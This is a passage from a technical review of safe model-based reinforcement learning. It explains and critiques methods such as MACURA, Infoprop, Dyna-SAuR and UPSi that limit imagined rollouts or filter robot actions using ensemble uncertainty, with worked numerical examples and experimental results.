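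RECREG has three modes. The first assumes the dynamics are known and guarantees safety from the start of training, provided the backup policy is safe in every starting state. The second estimates the dynamics from data and gives statistical guarantees, and the third learns the risk directly without a model. Most of the theory concerns small problems with a finite number of states. Another version is built on DreamerV3, and its guarantees hold only if the model is calibrated. Goodall and Belardinelli report that it reliably reduces violations and earns good returns compared with similar methods.

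### Rollouts that drift towards the familiar

Measuring the world model's uncertainty and distrusting imagined sequences where it is high could improve all of these methods. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested ensemble disagreement as a measure of this uncertainty in Dreamer's world model. The disagreement captured uncertainty about individual steps but did not reliably reflect the error that builds up over a long rollout.

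The reason appears to be that rollouts tend to drift towards internal states that the training data cover well. The networks agree again in those states, so the measured uncertainty falls while the imagined sequence moves further from what would really happen. For example, if a robot headed for a part of a room it had never seen, the rollout would gradually move it onto familiar open floor, where all the networks would confidently predict that nothing is in the way.

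This makes disagreement thresholds especially unreliable. Suppose the disagreement over four steps is 0.10, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.02, while the true error grows from 0.1 to 0.5. A rule that stops a rollout when disagreement exceeds 0.15 would never stop this one. CMBPO's rule, which adds up the disagreement, would approach its limit more and more slowly as the predictions got worse. Lowering the threshold would mostly cut off rollouts at their start, where the predictions are still fairly good.

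LAMBDA and the shields do not use such a threshold, but the same drift could mislead them. LAMBDA's highest cost estimate does not help if all five sampled models drift to the same safe states. Sampling 512 futures from one biased model reduces a shield's sampling error but not the model's bias, and the value functions that extend the shield's look-ahead learn from the same biased sequences. Berger and colleagues did not test these safety methods, so the size of the effect is unknown. Rollouts of 15 steps also have less time to drift than longer ones.

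Berger and colleagues note that ensemble uncertainty has worked well for models that predict joint angles and speeds directly, so their result is a reason not to reuse thresholds from those models in world models. Developers can measure the drift by replaying recorded actions in the world model and comparing the imagined states with the encoder's states for the real images. That check covers only behaviour the agent has already tried, which often excludes the sequences that matter most for safety.

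## Ending a rollout where the model is unsure: MACURA and Infoprop

Disagreement thresholds have worked better in models that predict joint angles and speeds directly than in Dreamer's internal states. MBPO, from Janner and colleagues, uses such a direct model but takes its rollout lengths from a schedule. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself*, which introduced the MACURA algorithm in 2024, objects that a model is never equally accurate everywhere, so trust in it should depend on the state. From one starting state the policy may stay in well-explored states for ten steps, and from another it may leave them immediately.

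### A bound for one region

Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a region of states in which the model is accurate enough to use. Start two rollouts from the same real state in $\mathcal{E}$ with the same policy $\pi$, one in the real environment and one in the model, and stop both before either leaves the region. If $T$ is the last step, then

$$\eta[\pi] \ge \tilde\eta[\pi] - 2r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,(t+1)\,\Delta_{\mathcal{E}}.$$

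Here $\eta[\pi]$ is the expected return of the real rollout, $\tilde\eta[\pi]$ is that of the simulated one, and $r_{\max}$ is the largest single-step reward. $\Delta_{\mathcal{E}}$ is the model's worst error inside the region, the largest total variation distance between the predicted and true next-state distributions. The factor $t+1$ appears because an error at one step carries over to every later step.

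If rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the worst error is 0.01, the real return over 10 steps can fall short of the simulated one by at most 1.0, out of a maximum return of 9.6. Over 100 steps, it can fall short by up to 54, out of a maximum of 63. An error this small therefore makes ten-step rollouts fairly trustworthy but guarantees little about long ones.

MBPO's bound has a term for how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. This bound has no such term because both rollouts start in the same state and follow the same policy. However, it covers only the part of the episode inside the region.

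MACURA cannot apply the theorem directly because it has no access to the real rollout. It stops when the simulated rollout leaves the region, on the assumption that the two rollouts stay close, which is least reliable where safety matters most. If a robot would really fall at step 4 but the simulated robot keeps walking within the region, the theorem's comparison ends at step 4, while the algorithm may continue to step 10.

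### How MACURA draws the boundary

MACURA also cannot measure the model's true error, so it uses the disagreement between the seven networks of its ensemble. For each pair, it merges the two predicted bell curves into one, giving more weight to the narrower curve, and averages the KL divergences of the two originals from the merged curve. The uncertainty $u$ of a step is the average over all pairs. For one variable, if both networks predict the same variance $\sigma^2$, a pair contributes

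$$\frac{(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2}{8\sigma^2}.$$

With means of 1.0 and 1.2 and a variance of 0.04, MACURA's measure is 0.125. When the variances are equal, it is a quarter of the divergence that CMBPO would calculate, so it has the same fault. In the earlier example, the familiar state (means 0.01 apart, standard deviation 0.005) scores 0.5 and the unfamiliar one (means 0.5 apart, standard deviation 0.5) scores 0.125, so the familiar state again looks more uncertain.

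MACURA's measure did better than the alternatives it was compared with, though the comparison covered only the simulated humanoid. With M2AC's measure, which compares one randomly chosen network with the rest, the agent reached a return of about 7,000 before learning collapsed. The combined spread of the ensemble, which Lu and colleagues had found to track model error best, worked but gave lower returns than MACURA's measure. The proposed explanation is that the combined spread includes the environment's own noise, which is no reason to distrust a model.

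*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the largest distance between any two networks' predictions, and ends an MBPO rollout when this distance exceeds a threshold. The measure does not divide by the variance, so it ranks the two states in the example correctly. In a test on Reacher, a simulated arm, the method performed worse than ordinary MBPO.

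MACURA sets its threshold from the data. Every rollout starts in a state that the agent has really visited, so the model's uncertainty about the first step shows what is normal on familiar ground. In each round of rollouts, the algorithm takes the value that 95% of these first steps stay below, averages it over all rounds so far, and multiplies the average by a scaling factor $\xi$:

$$\kappa = \xi \times \text{average of the 95\% values}.$$

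If the 95% value is 0.6 in the first round and 0.4 in the second, and $\xi$ is 2, the threshold $\kappa$ is 1.0. The algorithm ends a rollout at the first step whose uncertainty reaches $\kappa$ and discards that step. This can happen at the very first step, so some rollouts produce no data. Rollouts last at most 10 steps, because the bound keeps growing with length even inside the region.

The threshold fell during training on the humanoid as the model improved. With the threshold fixed at 300 or 150 instead, learning became unstable, at a different stage for each value.

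The scaling factor needs tuning for each task, with values ranging from 0.3 on Walker2d to 30 on Hopper. At 30, the "certain" region includes predictions far more uncertain than nearly all those the model makes from real states. Because the values vary so much between tasks, it matters more that Barkley and Fridovich-Keil did not retune MACURA extensively for their humanoid task.

### Better returns, partly from better exploration

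MACURA keeps MBPO's 5% share of real data and retrains the model after a preset number of real steps. The tests used five MuJoCo tasks, with five runs per method on each. MACURA learned substantially faster than MBPO and M2AC on most tasks, with the largest gains on Ant and Humanoid, and often ended with higher returns than SAC without a model. It also beat MBPO and M2AC on HalfCheetah with random noise added to the actions, at all three noise levels.

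Some of MACURA's lead comes from how it explores. In the main comparison, it explored the real environment with pink noise, random variation that is correlated from one step to the next, while MBPO and M2AC acted without any noise. With pink noise and its hand-tuned schedule, MBPO could compete with MACURA on some tasks. But performance on the humanoid dropped substantially when the researchers replaced MACURA's threshold with M2AC's rule, which always keeps a fixed fraction of the simulated data, even early on, when the best of the data may still be bad.

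Very low values of $\xi$ made learning unstable, even though a stricter threshold should give better data. The critic probably overfits because the remaining data covers too few situations. On HalfCheetah, both MBPO and MACURA also became unstable when training ran for a million real steps instead of 400,000.

### Separating noise from disagreement

MACURA determines when a rollout stops, but generates each step as MBPO does, by drawing from a randomly chosen network. The simulated data therefore contains unwanted variation from the networks' disagreement as well as the environment's own noise. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* with a random walk along a line. Over 100 steps, rollouts simulated in the usual way spread out much more than the real walks did.

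Their method, Infoprop, estimates the variation due to disagreement and removes it. Take an ensemble of two networks that predict means of 1.0 and 1.2 for some variable, each with a variance of 0.04. Drawing from a randomly chosen network gives a total variance of 0.05, of which 0.04 is predicted noise and 0.01 is disagreement. Infoprop instead does the following:

1. It fuses the two predictions into one, weighting each by the inverse of its variance. The fused mean is 1.1 and the fused variance is 0.04.
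2. It measures the disagreement as the average squared distance of the networks' means from the fused mean, which is $(0.1^2+0.1^2)/2 = 0.01$.
3. It draws a sample from a randomly chosen network, say 1.3, and treats it as a noisy reading of the state that the real environment would have reached.
4. It computes the gain $K$, the part of the sample's deviation that it attributes to the environment: $K = 0.04/(0.04+0.01) = 0.8$. Its best guess for the real state is then $1.1 + 0.8\,(1.3-1.1) = 1.26$, with a remaining variance of $(1-0.8)\times 0.04 = 0.008$.
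5. It draws the next state from a bell curve with mean 1.26 and variance 0.008, and continues the rollout from there.

Adding more networks does not shrink the fused variance in the first step. Combining two networks would halve the variance to 0.02 if they were independent measurements of one fixed quantity, but they learned from much the same data, and the goal is to reproduce the environment's noise, not to average it away. Infoprop uses covariance intersection, a rule from sensor fusion that suits sources whose errors may be correlated in unknown ways.

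The 0.008 is the uncertainty left once the sample is known, so it is not comparable with the 0.05 of the usual method. Over many samples, the best guess also varies, with a variance of $0.8^2 \times 0.05 = 0.032$, and adding 0.008 gives 0.04. Infoprop's simulated states therefore have exactly the fused variance. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that this holds in general.

Drawing directly from the fused curve would produce the same distribution with less work, but going through the sample is useful because the remaining variance measures how much the networks' disagreement has obscured. The table shows the same calculation for other pairs of means, with each network's variance still 0.04.

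| Predicted means | Disagreement variance | Gain | Remaining variance | Variance of the usual method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 and 1.3 | 0.04 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.1 and 2.1 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 1.04 |

The sample determines the real state when the networks agree perfectly. As their disagreement grows, the sample gives less information about that state, and the remaining variance approaches the predicted noise of 0.04.

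This measure ranks the familiar and unfamiliar states from the earlier example correctly, with remaining variances of 0.0000125 and 0.05. But it can never exceed the noise that the networks predict. If two networks each predict a standard deviation of 0.005 in an unfamiliar state, and their means are 0.5 apart, the remaining variance is about 0.000025. That is only twice the value for the familiar state, although the means are 50 times as far apart. Networks often predict a wider spread in unfamiliar states, but their training does not force them to. Infoprop assumes that, inside the region where it uses the model, the networks do not understate the noise and their predictions are right on average.

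### Two limits on lost information

Infoprop turns the remaining variance into an entropy, the number of bits needed to specify the real state given the simulated one. For a continuous variable the usual entropy formula can be negative. A variance of 0.008 gives $-1.44$ bits. A running total of such numbers would fall with every step, so no upper limit on it would ever end a rollout. Frauenknecht and colleagues therefore divide each variable's range into small intervals of width $\Delta z$ and count the bits needed to identify the right interval:

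$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(2\pi e\,\tilde\sigma^2) - \log_2 \Delta z,$$

where $\tilde\sigma^2$ is the remaining variance. With intervals of 0.01, the example comes to 5.2 bits. The formula is an approximation for intervals that are small compared with the spread. If the remaining variance were 0.000001, it would give $-1.27$ bits, although a real count of bits can't be negative.

A rollout ends when either of two conditions holds for any state variable:

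- The entropy of a single step exceeds $\lambda_1$, which means that the rollout has left the certain region.
- The sum of the entropies since the start of the rollout exceeds $\lambda_2$, which means that many small losses have added up.

After each round of retraining, the algorithm computes the entropy of a one-step prediction for every real transition in the replay buffer, separately for each variable. It sets $\lambda_1$ to the 99th percentile of these entropies and $\lambda_2$ to 100 times the 1st percentile. Suppose the two percentiles are 6 bits and 3 bits for some variable. A single step with an entropy of 7 bits then ends the rollout. The rollout also ends when the variable's total entropy reaches 300 bits, which takes 100 steps at 3 bits each or 60 steps at 5 bits each.

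Under the 99% rule, some familiar steps also fail the test. On Hopper, which has 11 state variables, between 1% and 11% of the real transitions would fail, depending on how often the variables exceed their limits together.

The interval width also affects the length of the rollouts. Making the intervals an eighth as wide adds 3 bits to every entropy. The single-step test is unaffected because its threshold also rises by 3 bits. But in the example, the total allowance doubles to 600 bits while a typical step uses 8 bits instead of 5, so the rollout can last 75 steps instead of 60.

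Adding the entropies is better justified than CMBPO's sum of disagreements, because the total equals the uncertainty about the whole real trajectory given the simulated one. But the total does not depend on whether the environment amplifies deviations. If every step leaves a variance of 0.008 and the dynamics multiply existing deviations by 0.9, the simulated state after 50 steps is off by about 0.2 (one standard deviation). If they multiply them by 1.1, it is off by about 23, though the total is the same. This does no harm as long as the predictions are right on average, because the rollout could still really happen. In an unstable system, though, a small bias shared by all the networks would also grow, without adding to the total.

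### Rollouts of up to 100 steps

The complete algorithm, Infoprop-Dyna, is MBPO with these rollouts. It builds on MACURA's code, where 5% of the policy's training data is real. Every 250 real steps, it retrains the model and starts 100,000 rollouts, or 400 per real step. Each rollout can last up to 100 steps, so the algorithm generates at most 40,000 simulated transitions per real one, four times MBPO's maximum.

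In MuJoCo tests with five runs per task, Infoprop-Dyna matched or beat MACURA's returns on HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Hopper and Ant. It also clearly beat MBPO, and it beat SAC with a fraction of the real data. Frauenknecht and colleagues did not tune its thresholds for each task, whereas MACURA needed a separate scaling factor for each. Infoprop-Dyna's rollouts were on average much longer than those of earlier methods on every task except Ant, where they shrank during training. Frauenknecht and colleagues suspect the Ant model overfitted its earliest data.

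In a comparison of simulated data on Hopper after 120,000 real steps, MBPO's rollouts ran for 11 steps and MACURA's for at most 10, and both produced severe outliers that the real data did not contain. Infoprop's rollouts ran for up to 100 steps and stayed close to the real distribution. When all three methods could run for 100 steps, MACURA's data was good at first but deteriorated later, which supports tracking accumulated losses. The published plots for Hopper show only one or two of its 11 state variables, so they do not rule out errors in the others.

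On the humanoid, returns became unstable towards the end of training. The fault probably lay in the critic, because the simulated data still matched the real data and the critic's loss peaked when performance fell. Results on Hopper also fit this explanation. Lowering the single-step limit from the 99% to the 97% value gave the cleanest data but the least stable learning, while raising it to the 99.99% value made learning steadier. Layer normalisation, a standard technique that keeps the signals inside a network on a common scale, made learning stable even at the strictest setting. Cleaner simulated data can therefore expose weaknesses in a learner that worked well enough with noisier data.

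### Measuring the distance to real data

To catch errors that all the networks share, an algorithm can instead check how far a simulated state is from the real states the agent has seen. *When to Trust Your Data* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) adds such an out-of-distribution filter to MBPO. The filter measures the distance from each simulated state to the nearest state in the replay buffer and discards the simulated state if that distance exceeds a threshold. An approximate search keeps this fast as the buffer grows.

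The justification is a bound on the distance between a simulated next state and a real one. The bound has a term that grows in proportion to the distance between their starting points, plus terms for noise and estimation error. It assumes that the model's prediction changes gradually with the state and action, which fits free movement better than contact. A foot one millimetre above the floor and a foot touching it are in nearly the same state, but their next states can be very different.

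Li and colleagues tried a fixed threshold and one that loosens over time. The second keeps only the first step of each rollout in the first episode, keeps every step in the last, and interpolates in between. Like MBPO's schedule, it depends on the episode number, not on how good the model has become. In the experiments the filter compares only states, so in a familiar state it accepts even actions the agent has never tried. This is a serious omission for safe learning, because the danger often comes from the action.

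The filter removes individual points instead of ending the rollout, so it may drop the second step and keep the third. This is reasonable for SAC, which learns from one transition at a time, because a prediction from a familiar state can be accurate even if the rollout reached that state through a bad prediction. The filter would be less suitable for methods that add up costs along a rollout, because the missing steps could contain the violations.

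On three MuJoCo tasks, MBPO with the filter and longer rollouts needed fewer real steps than ordinary MBPO to reach the same return, even with a single network instead of an ensemble. The evidence is limited because Li and colleagues ran only one repetition each on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with ten on the inverted pendulum, and did not compare the filter with MACURA.

### Eleven minutes on a real robot

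In *Learning to Race in Minutes*, Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe (2026) tested Infoprop-Dyna on the Mini Wheelbot, the unicycle robot mentioned at the start. The robot is unstable, and classic linear methods cannot control its heading (*The Mini Wheelbot*, 2025). It can also reset itself automatically between trials, which presumably makes a fall less disruptive than on most hardware.

The task was to drive round a fixed track as fast as possible. The policy received the robot's estimated physical state and the relative positions of the next 30 points on the track, and set the motor torques directly. The reward increased with speed along the track and decreased with distance from the centre line, with a penalty for crashing or leaving the track. The model predicted only the robot's physical state, because the program could calculate the relative positions of the track points from the track's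 known geometry. Since the onboard sensors give only an estimate of the state, the model took as input a short history of estimates and motor commands.

Training began with one minute of data that the researchers collected by steering the robot with a joystick through an approximate model predictive controller (AMPC). A model predictive controller uses a model of the machine to plan a short way ahead and replans at every step, and an approximate one uses a faster substitute for the planning. After that, the robot collected data with the current policy and sent it to a computing cluster, which retrained the model and the policy and periodically returned new policy weights. Because many simulations ran in parallel, training took about as long as collecting the data.

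The robot learned to take corners within the first five minutes of real experience and completed its first lap after six. By seven or eight minutes it was completing several laps but still wobbled in tight turns. It reached its best performance after 11 minutes.

| Controller | Average speed | Top speed |
|---|---|---|
| AMPC | 0.15 m/s | 0.33 m/s |
| Learned policy | 0.50 m/s | 0.97 m/s |

The learned policy also kept closer to the centre line and completed more than three times as many laps. It took fast corners by letting the wheel slip in a controlled way, whereas the AMPC turned the robot with gyroscopic effects. Slipping is hard to reproduce in a hand-written simulator, so a model that learns it from the robot's data has an advantage.

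The result comes from a single training run on one track, and the AMPC is a modest baseline because nobody had designed a controller for this task before. Subhasish and colleagues report neither the share of real data nor the rollout length.

The experiment tested racing, not safety. Crashes appear only as a penalty in the reward, and there is no count of the robot's falls. Infoprop's limits also apply only to simulated rollouts, so they did not stop the physical robot from entering states where the model was unreliable. Ending a rollout early does not penalise the policy for leaving the region where the model is certain, because the critic estimates the return from that point on. MACURA and Infoprop-Dyna use pink noise in the real environment to reach new states and enlarge that region. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe two later safety methods, Dyna-SAuR and UPSi, that build on Infoprop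 but steer the agent away from both failures and uncertain regions.

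## Screening the actions taken in real episodes: Dyna-SAuR and UPSi

Dyna-SAuR and UPSi, the two safety methods that build on Infoprop, use filters that change a risky action before the machine carries it out. Dyna-SAuR learns its filter in simulation before each round of real episodes (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026, *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*). UPSi solves a planning problem before every real action (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*).

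### Viable and unviable states

For Dyna-SAuR, the engineer defines which states count as failures, such as the robot having fallen. Eisele and colleagues count every other state as safe. This includes irrecoverable states, which they call safe but unviable and which Thomas and colleagues count as unsafe.

A state belongs to the finite-horizon viability kernel if at least one policy can keep the system out of failure for $T$ steps with high probability:

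$$\mathcal{S}_V = \{\, s : \text{some policy } \pi \text{ has } P_\pi(\text{no failure within } T \text{ steps} \mid s) \ge 1-\delta \,\}.$$

The horizon has to be finite because the theory allows noise of any size, so every step carries some small risk. A system with a 0.01% chance of failing at each step has a 99% chance of surviving 100 steps, but a 37% chance of surviving 10,000.

Dyna-SAuR uses a smaller kernel, in which the policy must also keep the system inside the certain region for those $T$ steps. If the model is accurate in that region, a state in this smaller kernel is viable in reality too. However, a harmless state that the robot has never visited counts as unviable until there is data about it.

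### One cut through the action space

The filter has to separate viable actions from unviable ones in each state. Eisele and colleagues assume that the system is control-affine, which means that doubling the torque in a given state doubles its effect. The boundary between them is then flat (a point for a robot with one motor, a line for two and a hyperplane for more). An action $a$ is allowed if $w^\top a \ge b$, where $w$ points towards the allowed side and $b$ sets the position of the boundary. The filter replaces a forbidden action with the nearest allowed one.

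DH-RL, an earlier method that Dyna-SAuR extends, has a network output $w$ and $b$ directly. That makes the search harder than necessary. Doubling both numbers gives the same boundary, and some choices put the boundary outside the range of possible actions. In Dyna-SAuR, the network outputs a vector $u$ with one entry per motor and a length between 0 and 1, from which the algorithm computes

$$w = \frac{u}{\|u\|_2}, \qquad b = (2\|u\|_2 - 1)\,\|w\|_1.$$

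The direction of $u$ determines which side to allow, and its length determines how much to forbid. For two motors that each accept commands from $-1$ to 1, $u = (0.6, 0)$ gives $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0.2$, so the first motor's command must be at least 0.2. If the policy proposes $(-0.5, 0.3)$, the robot executes $(0.2, 0.3)$. A length of 0.9 would raise the minimum to 0.8, while a length of 0.1 would lower it to $-0.8$ and allow almost every command. Eisele and colleagues prove that every boundary that crosses the action range corresponds to exactly one $u$.

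A single flat boundary cannot forbid both extremes of an action, so it cannot, for example, allow only gentle steering. Walking robots also probably fit the control-affine assumption poorly, because the force on a foot striking the ground is not proportional to the motor command. Eisele and colleagues leave systems that are not control-affine to future work.

### A reward for staying alive

The filter is itself a reinforcement learner, and its reward has nothing to do with the task. It earns 1 for every simulated step inside the certain and safe region. When it leaves that region, it receives $-1/(1-\gamma)$ and the rollout ends. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the final penalty is 100, and a rollout that leaves the region after $T_F$ steps has a return of

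$$\frac{1 - 2\gamma^{T_F}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The return is $-100$ for immediate failure and approaches 100 if failure never occurs. In Safe MBPO, a fast gait could earn enough reward to outweigh the penalty for an occasional fall. That cannot happen here because the filter gets no reward for speed.

The filter's value $Q$ in a state also gives a lower bound on the expected time to failure:

$$\mathbb{E}[T_F] \ge \log_\gamma\!\left(\frac{1 - Q\,(1-\gamma)}{2}\right).$$

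For $Q = 50$, the expression in brackets is $(1-0.5)/2 = 0.25$, and $\ln 0.25/\ln 0.99$ is about 138 steps.

| Filter's value $Q$ | Expected steps to failure, at least |
|---|---|
| −50 | 29 |
| 0 | 69 |
| 50 | 138 |
| 90 | 298 |
| 99 | 527 |

The result is a bound rather than an equation because the return levels off as survival gets longer. Two filters with the same average survival time can therefore have different values, and the one whose survival time varies more has the lower value.

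However, an average can hide a large immediate risk. A state with a 25% chance of failing at once and a 75% chance of never failing also has a value of 50, since $0.25 \times (-100) + 0.75 \times 100 = 50$. The bound is correct because the expected time to failure is infinite, but the viability kernel would exclude this state for any $\delta$ below 25%. The bound also applies to the true value in the model, but the algorithm has only a critic's estimate of that value.

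A filter trained on survival alone could become needlessly strict, so the training objective is $Q - c\|u\|_2$, where the second term favours looser boundaries. Eisele and colleagues set $c$ to 0.1 on CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, and to 1 on the walking robot Walker. Failing immediately rather than never lowers the value by 200 points, so on Walker a looser boundary can justify at most an extra 0.5% chance of immediate failure in any one state.

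Since the filter has to handle any action the control policy proposes, half of its training rollouts use the previous control policy with added noise and the other half use noise alone. Many rollouts start from states that came before an earlier simulated failure, by 10 to 50 steps on CartPole and 20 to 100 on Walker. If a rollout starts too late, no action can prevent the failure, and if it starts too early, there is little to learn. The window is in effect a guess at the safety horizon, which Safe MBPO also needed. A poor guess should do less harm here because it changes only where rollouts begin, not how long they run.

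### From the first dataset to a looser filter

The algorithm starts from a dataset of real transitions and then repeats five steps:

1. Train an ensemble of seven networks on all the real data so far.
2. Train the filter in Infoprop rollouts from this model. A rollout ends with the penalty if it reaches a failure state or leaves the certain region. It ends without the penalty if the accumulated loss of information reaches Infoprop's second limit.
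3. Test the filter in 2,000 simulated rollouts on CartPole or 1,000 on Walker, and measure how long they last on average. Go back to step 2 unless the average has stopped improving.
4. Train the control policy for 40,000 real steps, passing every action through the filter. Simulated rollouts through the same filter supply additional training data.
5. Add the new real transitions to the dataset and return to step 1.

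Eisele and colleagues describe step 3 as a check that the filter works, but the test is relative, so the real episodes begin even if the filter stops improving at a mediocre level.

In step 4, the robot can act freely up to the edge of the certain region. Data from near the edge makes the networks agree a little further out, so the next certain region is usually larger and the next filter looser. The algorithm trains both the model and the control policy on the real data, but stores a different action for each. The model learns from the action the robot executed, because that action caused the movement. The control policy learns from the action it proposed, because the filter is in effect part of its environment. The algorithm also subtracts the distance between the two actions from the policy's reward, which discourages the policy from relying on corrections.

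Eisele and colleagues restart both policies from random weights in every round to avoid local optima, citing research on how reinforcement learners tend to overfit their earliest experience. Restarting makes sense here because the task changes between rounds. The old filter has learned to avoid places that are now well understood, and the old control policy has learned to work around that filter.

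Restarting is slow. One round of filter training takes about 40 minutes on CartPole and 7 hours on Walker. Restarting also means that an untrained policy starts acting in the real environment in every round, protected only by the filter. Eisele and colleagues suggest that future work reuse the earlier policies to save computing time.

### CartPole and Walker

The CartPole task is harder than the usual one. The cart has to reach a goal at position 4.1 on a track that ends at 4.8, without letting the pole tilt by more than 24 degrees. To earn a high return, it must move fast towards the end of the track and brake late. On MuJoCo's Walker, a two-legged robot has to move forward while keeping its torso between set heights and within 52 degrees of upright. The upper height limit makes jumping risky because the robot cannot correct too strong a jump once it is in the air.

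The baselines were PPO-Lagrangian; DH-RL, which learns its filter by interacting with the real environment; and Infoprop-Dyna, which has no filter. Each method had ten runs per task.

Dyna-SAuR accumulated at least 100 times fewer failures than any baseline on both tasks, and at most one failure per run on CartPole. It earned more reward than the other two safe methods on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna earned the most on both tasks, so the filter still reduces performance somewhat. The method has no formal guarantee, and Frauenknecht and colleagues call it a sampling-based approximation to more rigorous filters.

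Eisele and colleagues tested the design by removing one part at a time:

- With a network that output $w$ and $b$ directly, as in DH-RL, the algorithm could not learn a reliable filter that still allowed high returns. On Walker, this version had the most failures and the lowest return.
- Without the term that favours looser boundaries, the filter on CartPole still prevented failures, but the control policy earned less.
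- Without the special starting states, failures on CartPole increased and returns fell slightly.

Changing the filter's discount factor to 0.98 or 0.995 made no significant difference on CartPole. This is reassuring because the discount factor sets the filter's effective horizon, which is about 50 steps at 0.98 and 200 at 0.995.

Another experiment tested whether the model's predictions are accurate inside the certain region. For the models from the first five rounds of one CartPole run, the researchers compared predictions with the true next state on a grid of states, with 32 actions in each. Every prediction inside the certain region was off by less than 0.01, and the accurately modelled area was much larger than the certain region. This supports the central assumption, but the test covered only single steps, while the filter depends on long rollouts, in which small errors can compound.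 The grid also covered only a moving cart with an upright, still pole, or a moving pole on a still, centred cart, whereas the task pushes the agent towards a fast cart with a tilted pole near the end of the track.

The certain region grew a great deal on CartPole, where the first dataset lay far from the goal, and returns rose with it. On Walker, the region grew less and returns stagnated. Eisele and colleagues conclude that the method is limited in how efficiently it can expand the region in systems with many variables, and suggest deliberately exploring the unfamiliar parts of the model.

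### Failures before the count starts

Dyna-SAuR needs real data to start, and its figures leave out any failures that happened while that data was collected. The CartPole dataset has 30,000 steps from a standard balancing controller with added noise, with a random action replacing the controller's at every second step. The Walker dataset has 4 million steps, 100 times as many as the robot takes in one round of Dyna-SAuR and 13 times as many as MBPO's whole training run on Walker2d. A partly trained reinforcement learner collected it, with the same kinds of disturbance. Neither dataset was collected under a safety constraint, so some failures are likely. If the robot had fallen once in every 10,000 steps, the Walker dataset would contain 400 falls.

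The comparison between methods is still fair, because Infoprop-Dyna received the same dataset, and PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL trained for the same number of real steps before the count of their failures began. But the hundredfold reduction covers only failures after this long head start, not the total number a new machine would have.

According to Eisele and colleagues, any logged data could replace these datasets. But the filter needs data on what a wide range of actions would do in each state, because it approves every action on one side of the boundary. Six motors with only three torque levels each give 729 combinations, and the logs of a careful controller would contain few of them. That is why Walker needed so much data, though only around the states where the partly trained agent moved. The final policy learned a walking gait that the dataset did not contain.

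### Planning a way back before every step

The second approach needs far less data but much more computation while the machine runs. A predictive safety filter takes the policy's proposed action and searches for a sequence of $N$ actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Every predicted state must satisfy the constraints, and the last must lie in the terminal set, where a simple backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the search succeeds, the machine executes the first action and the filter plans again at the next step. If it fails, the machine continues with the previous plan, which still leads to the terminal set.

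With a terminal set, a short plan is no longer dangerous, but it makes the filter very cautious. If the braking car plans 5 steps of a tenth of a second, it can lose 2.5 metres per second in that time. If the terminal set contains only speeds up to 10 metres per second, the filter never lets the car exceed 12.5, even on an empty road. The terminal set has to grow during training or the agent will learn little.

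Noise complicates the plan because each action can lead to a range of states. The filter handles this by surrounding the planned path with a tube that should contain every state the system could reach. With one state variable, the tube's half-width $r$ grows according to

$$r_{n+1} = |F|\,r_n + \rho + e,$$

where $F$ is the factor by which the dynamics stretch existing deviations, $\rho$ is the largest disturbance in one step and $e$ allows for the error of treating curved dynamics as straight. The tube therefore widens in the same way as a compounding model error, and fastest in unstable systems. A feedback controller that corrects deviations as they arise can bring $F$ below 1, and the width then levels off.

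### The 2024 forerunner

In *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (2024), Gronauer, Haider and colleagues combined such tubes with an ensemble of neural networks, to their knowledge for the first time. Their filter, X-MPSC, simulates one tube for each of five networks and rejects a plan if any tube violates the constraints. Safe MBPO instead averages one network's prediction of a violation with the other networks' predictions.

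Training starts with 8,000 real steps from a safe but conservative controller, which take less than three minutes at 50 steps per second. The policy then learns by MBPO. The policy's training data is 10% real on three of the four tasks and entirely real on the fourth, and the simulated rollouts are 1 to 5 steps long. The ensemble is retrained every epoch. The terminal set is the convex hull (the smallest region without dents that contains them all) of the states where the search succeeded 5 to 20 epochs earlier. The delay gives the model time to improve before the agent relies on the new states.

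The "real" environments were simulations of a pendulum, a cart with a pole, a two-jointed arm and a drone, with five runs each. X-MPSC had significantly fewer violations than five safe reinforcement learning methods without a model of this kind, but earned slightly less reward than the best of them. Adding a rough physical model with parameters off by 20% reduced violations by about a factor of ten, and to zero on the pendulum.

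The search failed in at most 2% of steps on most tasks, but in about 39% in the worst runs on the arm. It was also slow. On the pendulum, the simplest task, computing a 5-step plan took about 0.7 seconds and a 10-step plan almost 8 seconds, while a machine that acts 50 times a second has 0.02 seconds for each action. Computing time rose so steeply with network size that Gronauer and colleagues used at most 20 neurons per layer. Dyna-SAuR's model has 200 per layer, and its filter runs one small network and a simple projection at each step.

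### A constraint on certainty

UPSi attributes X-MPSC's frequent failures to its lack of a safeguard against model exploitation. In an unfamiliar state, all five tubes can be narrow and well inside the constraints even though they are wrong. UPSi fuses the networks' predictions into one, as Infoprop does, and simulates a single tube from it. It also constrains the whole tube to stay in the region where the model is certain.

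UPSi measures certainty by Infoprop's gain, averaged over the state variables, and the plan may only pass through states where the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold is easy to tune because the gain always lies between 0 and 1. But like the measures in CMBPO and MACURA, the gain can indicate more certainty in an unfamiliar state than in a familiar one. In the earlier example of two networks, the gain is 0.5 in the familiar state and 0.8 in the unfamiliar one. Dyna-SAuR avoids this problem by using Infoprop's entropy.

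The main theorem states that the tube contains every state the real system can reach. It rests on several assumptions:

- The real noise is bounded.
- Infoprop's assumptions hold inside the certain region: no network understates the noise, and the predictions are right on average.
- The dynamics are smooth, and the engineer knows how quickly their slope and the noise can change. This excludes impacts, such as a foot hitting the floor.

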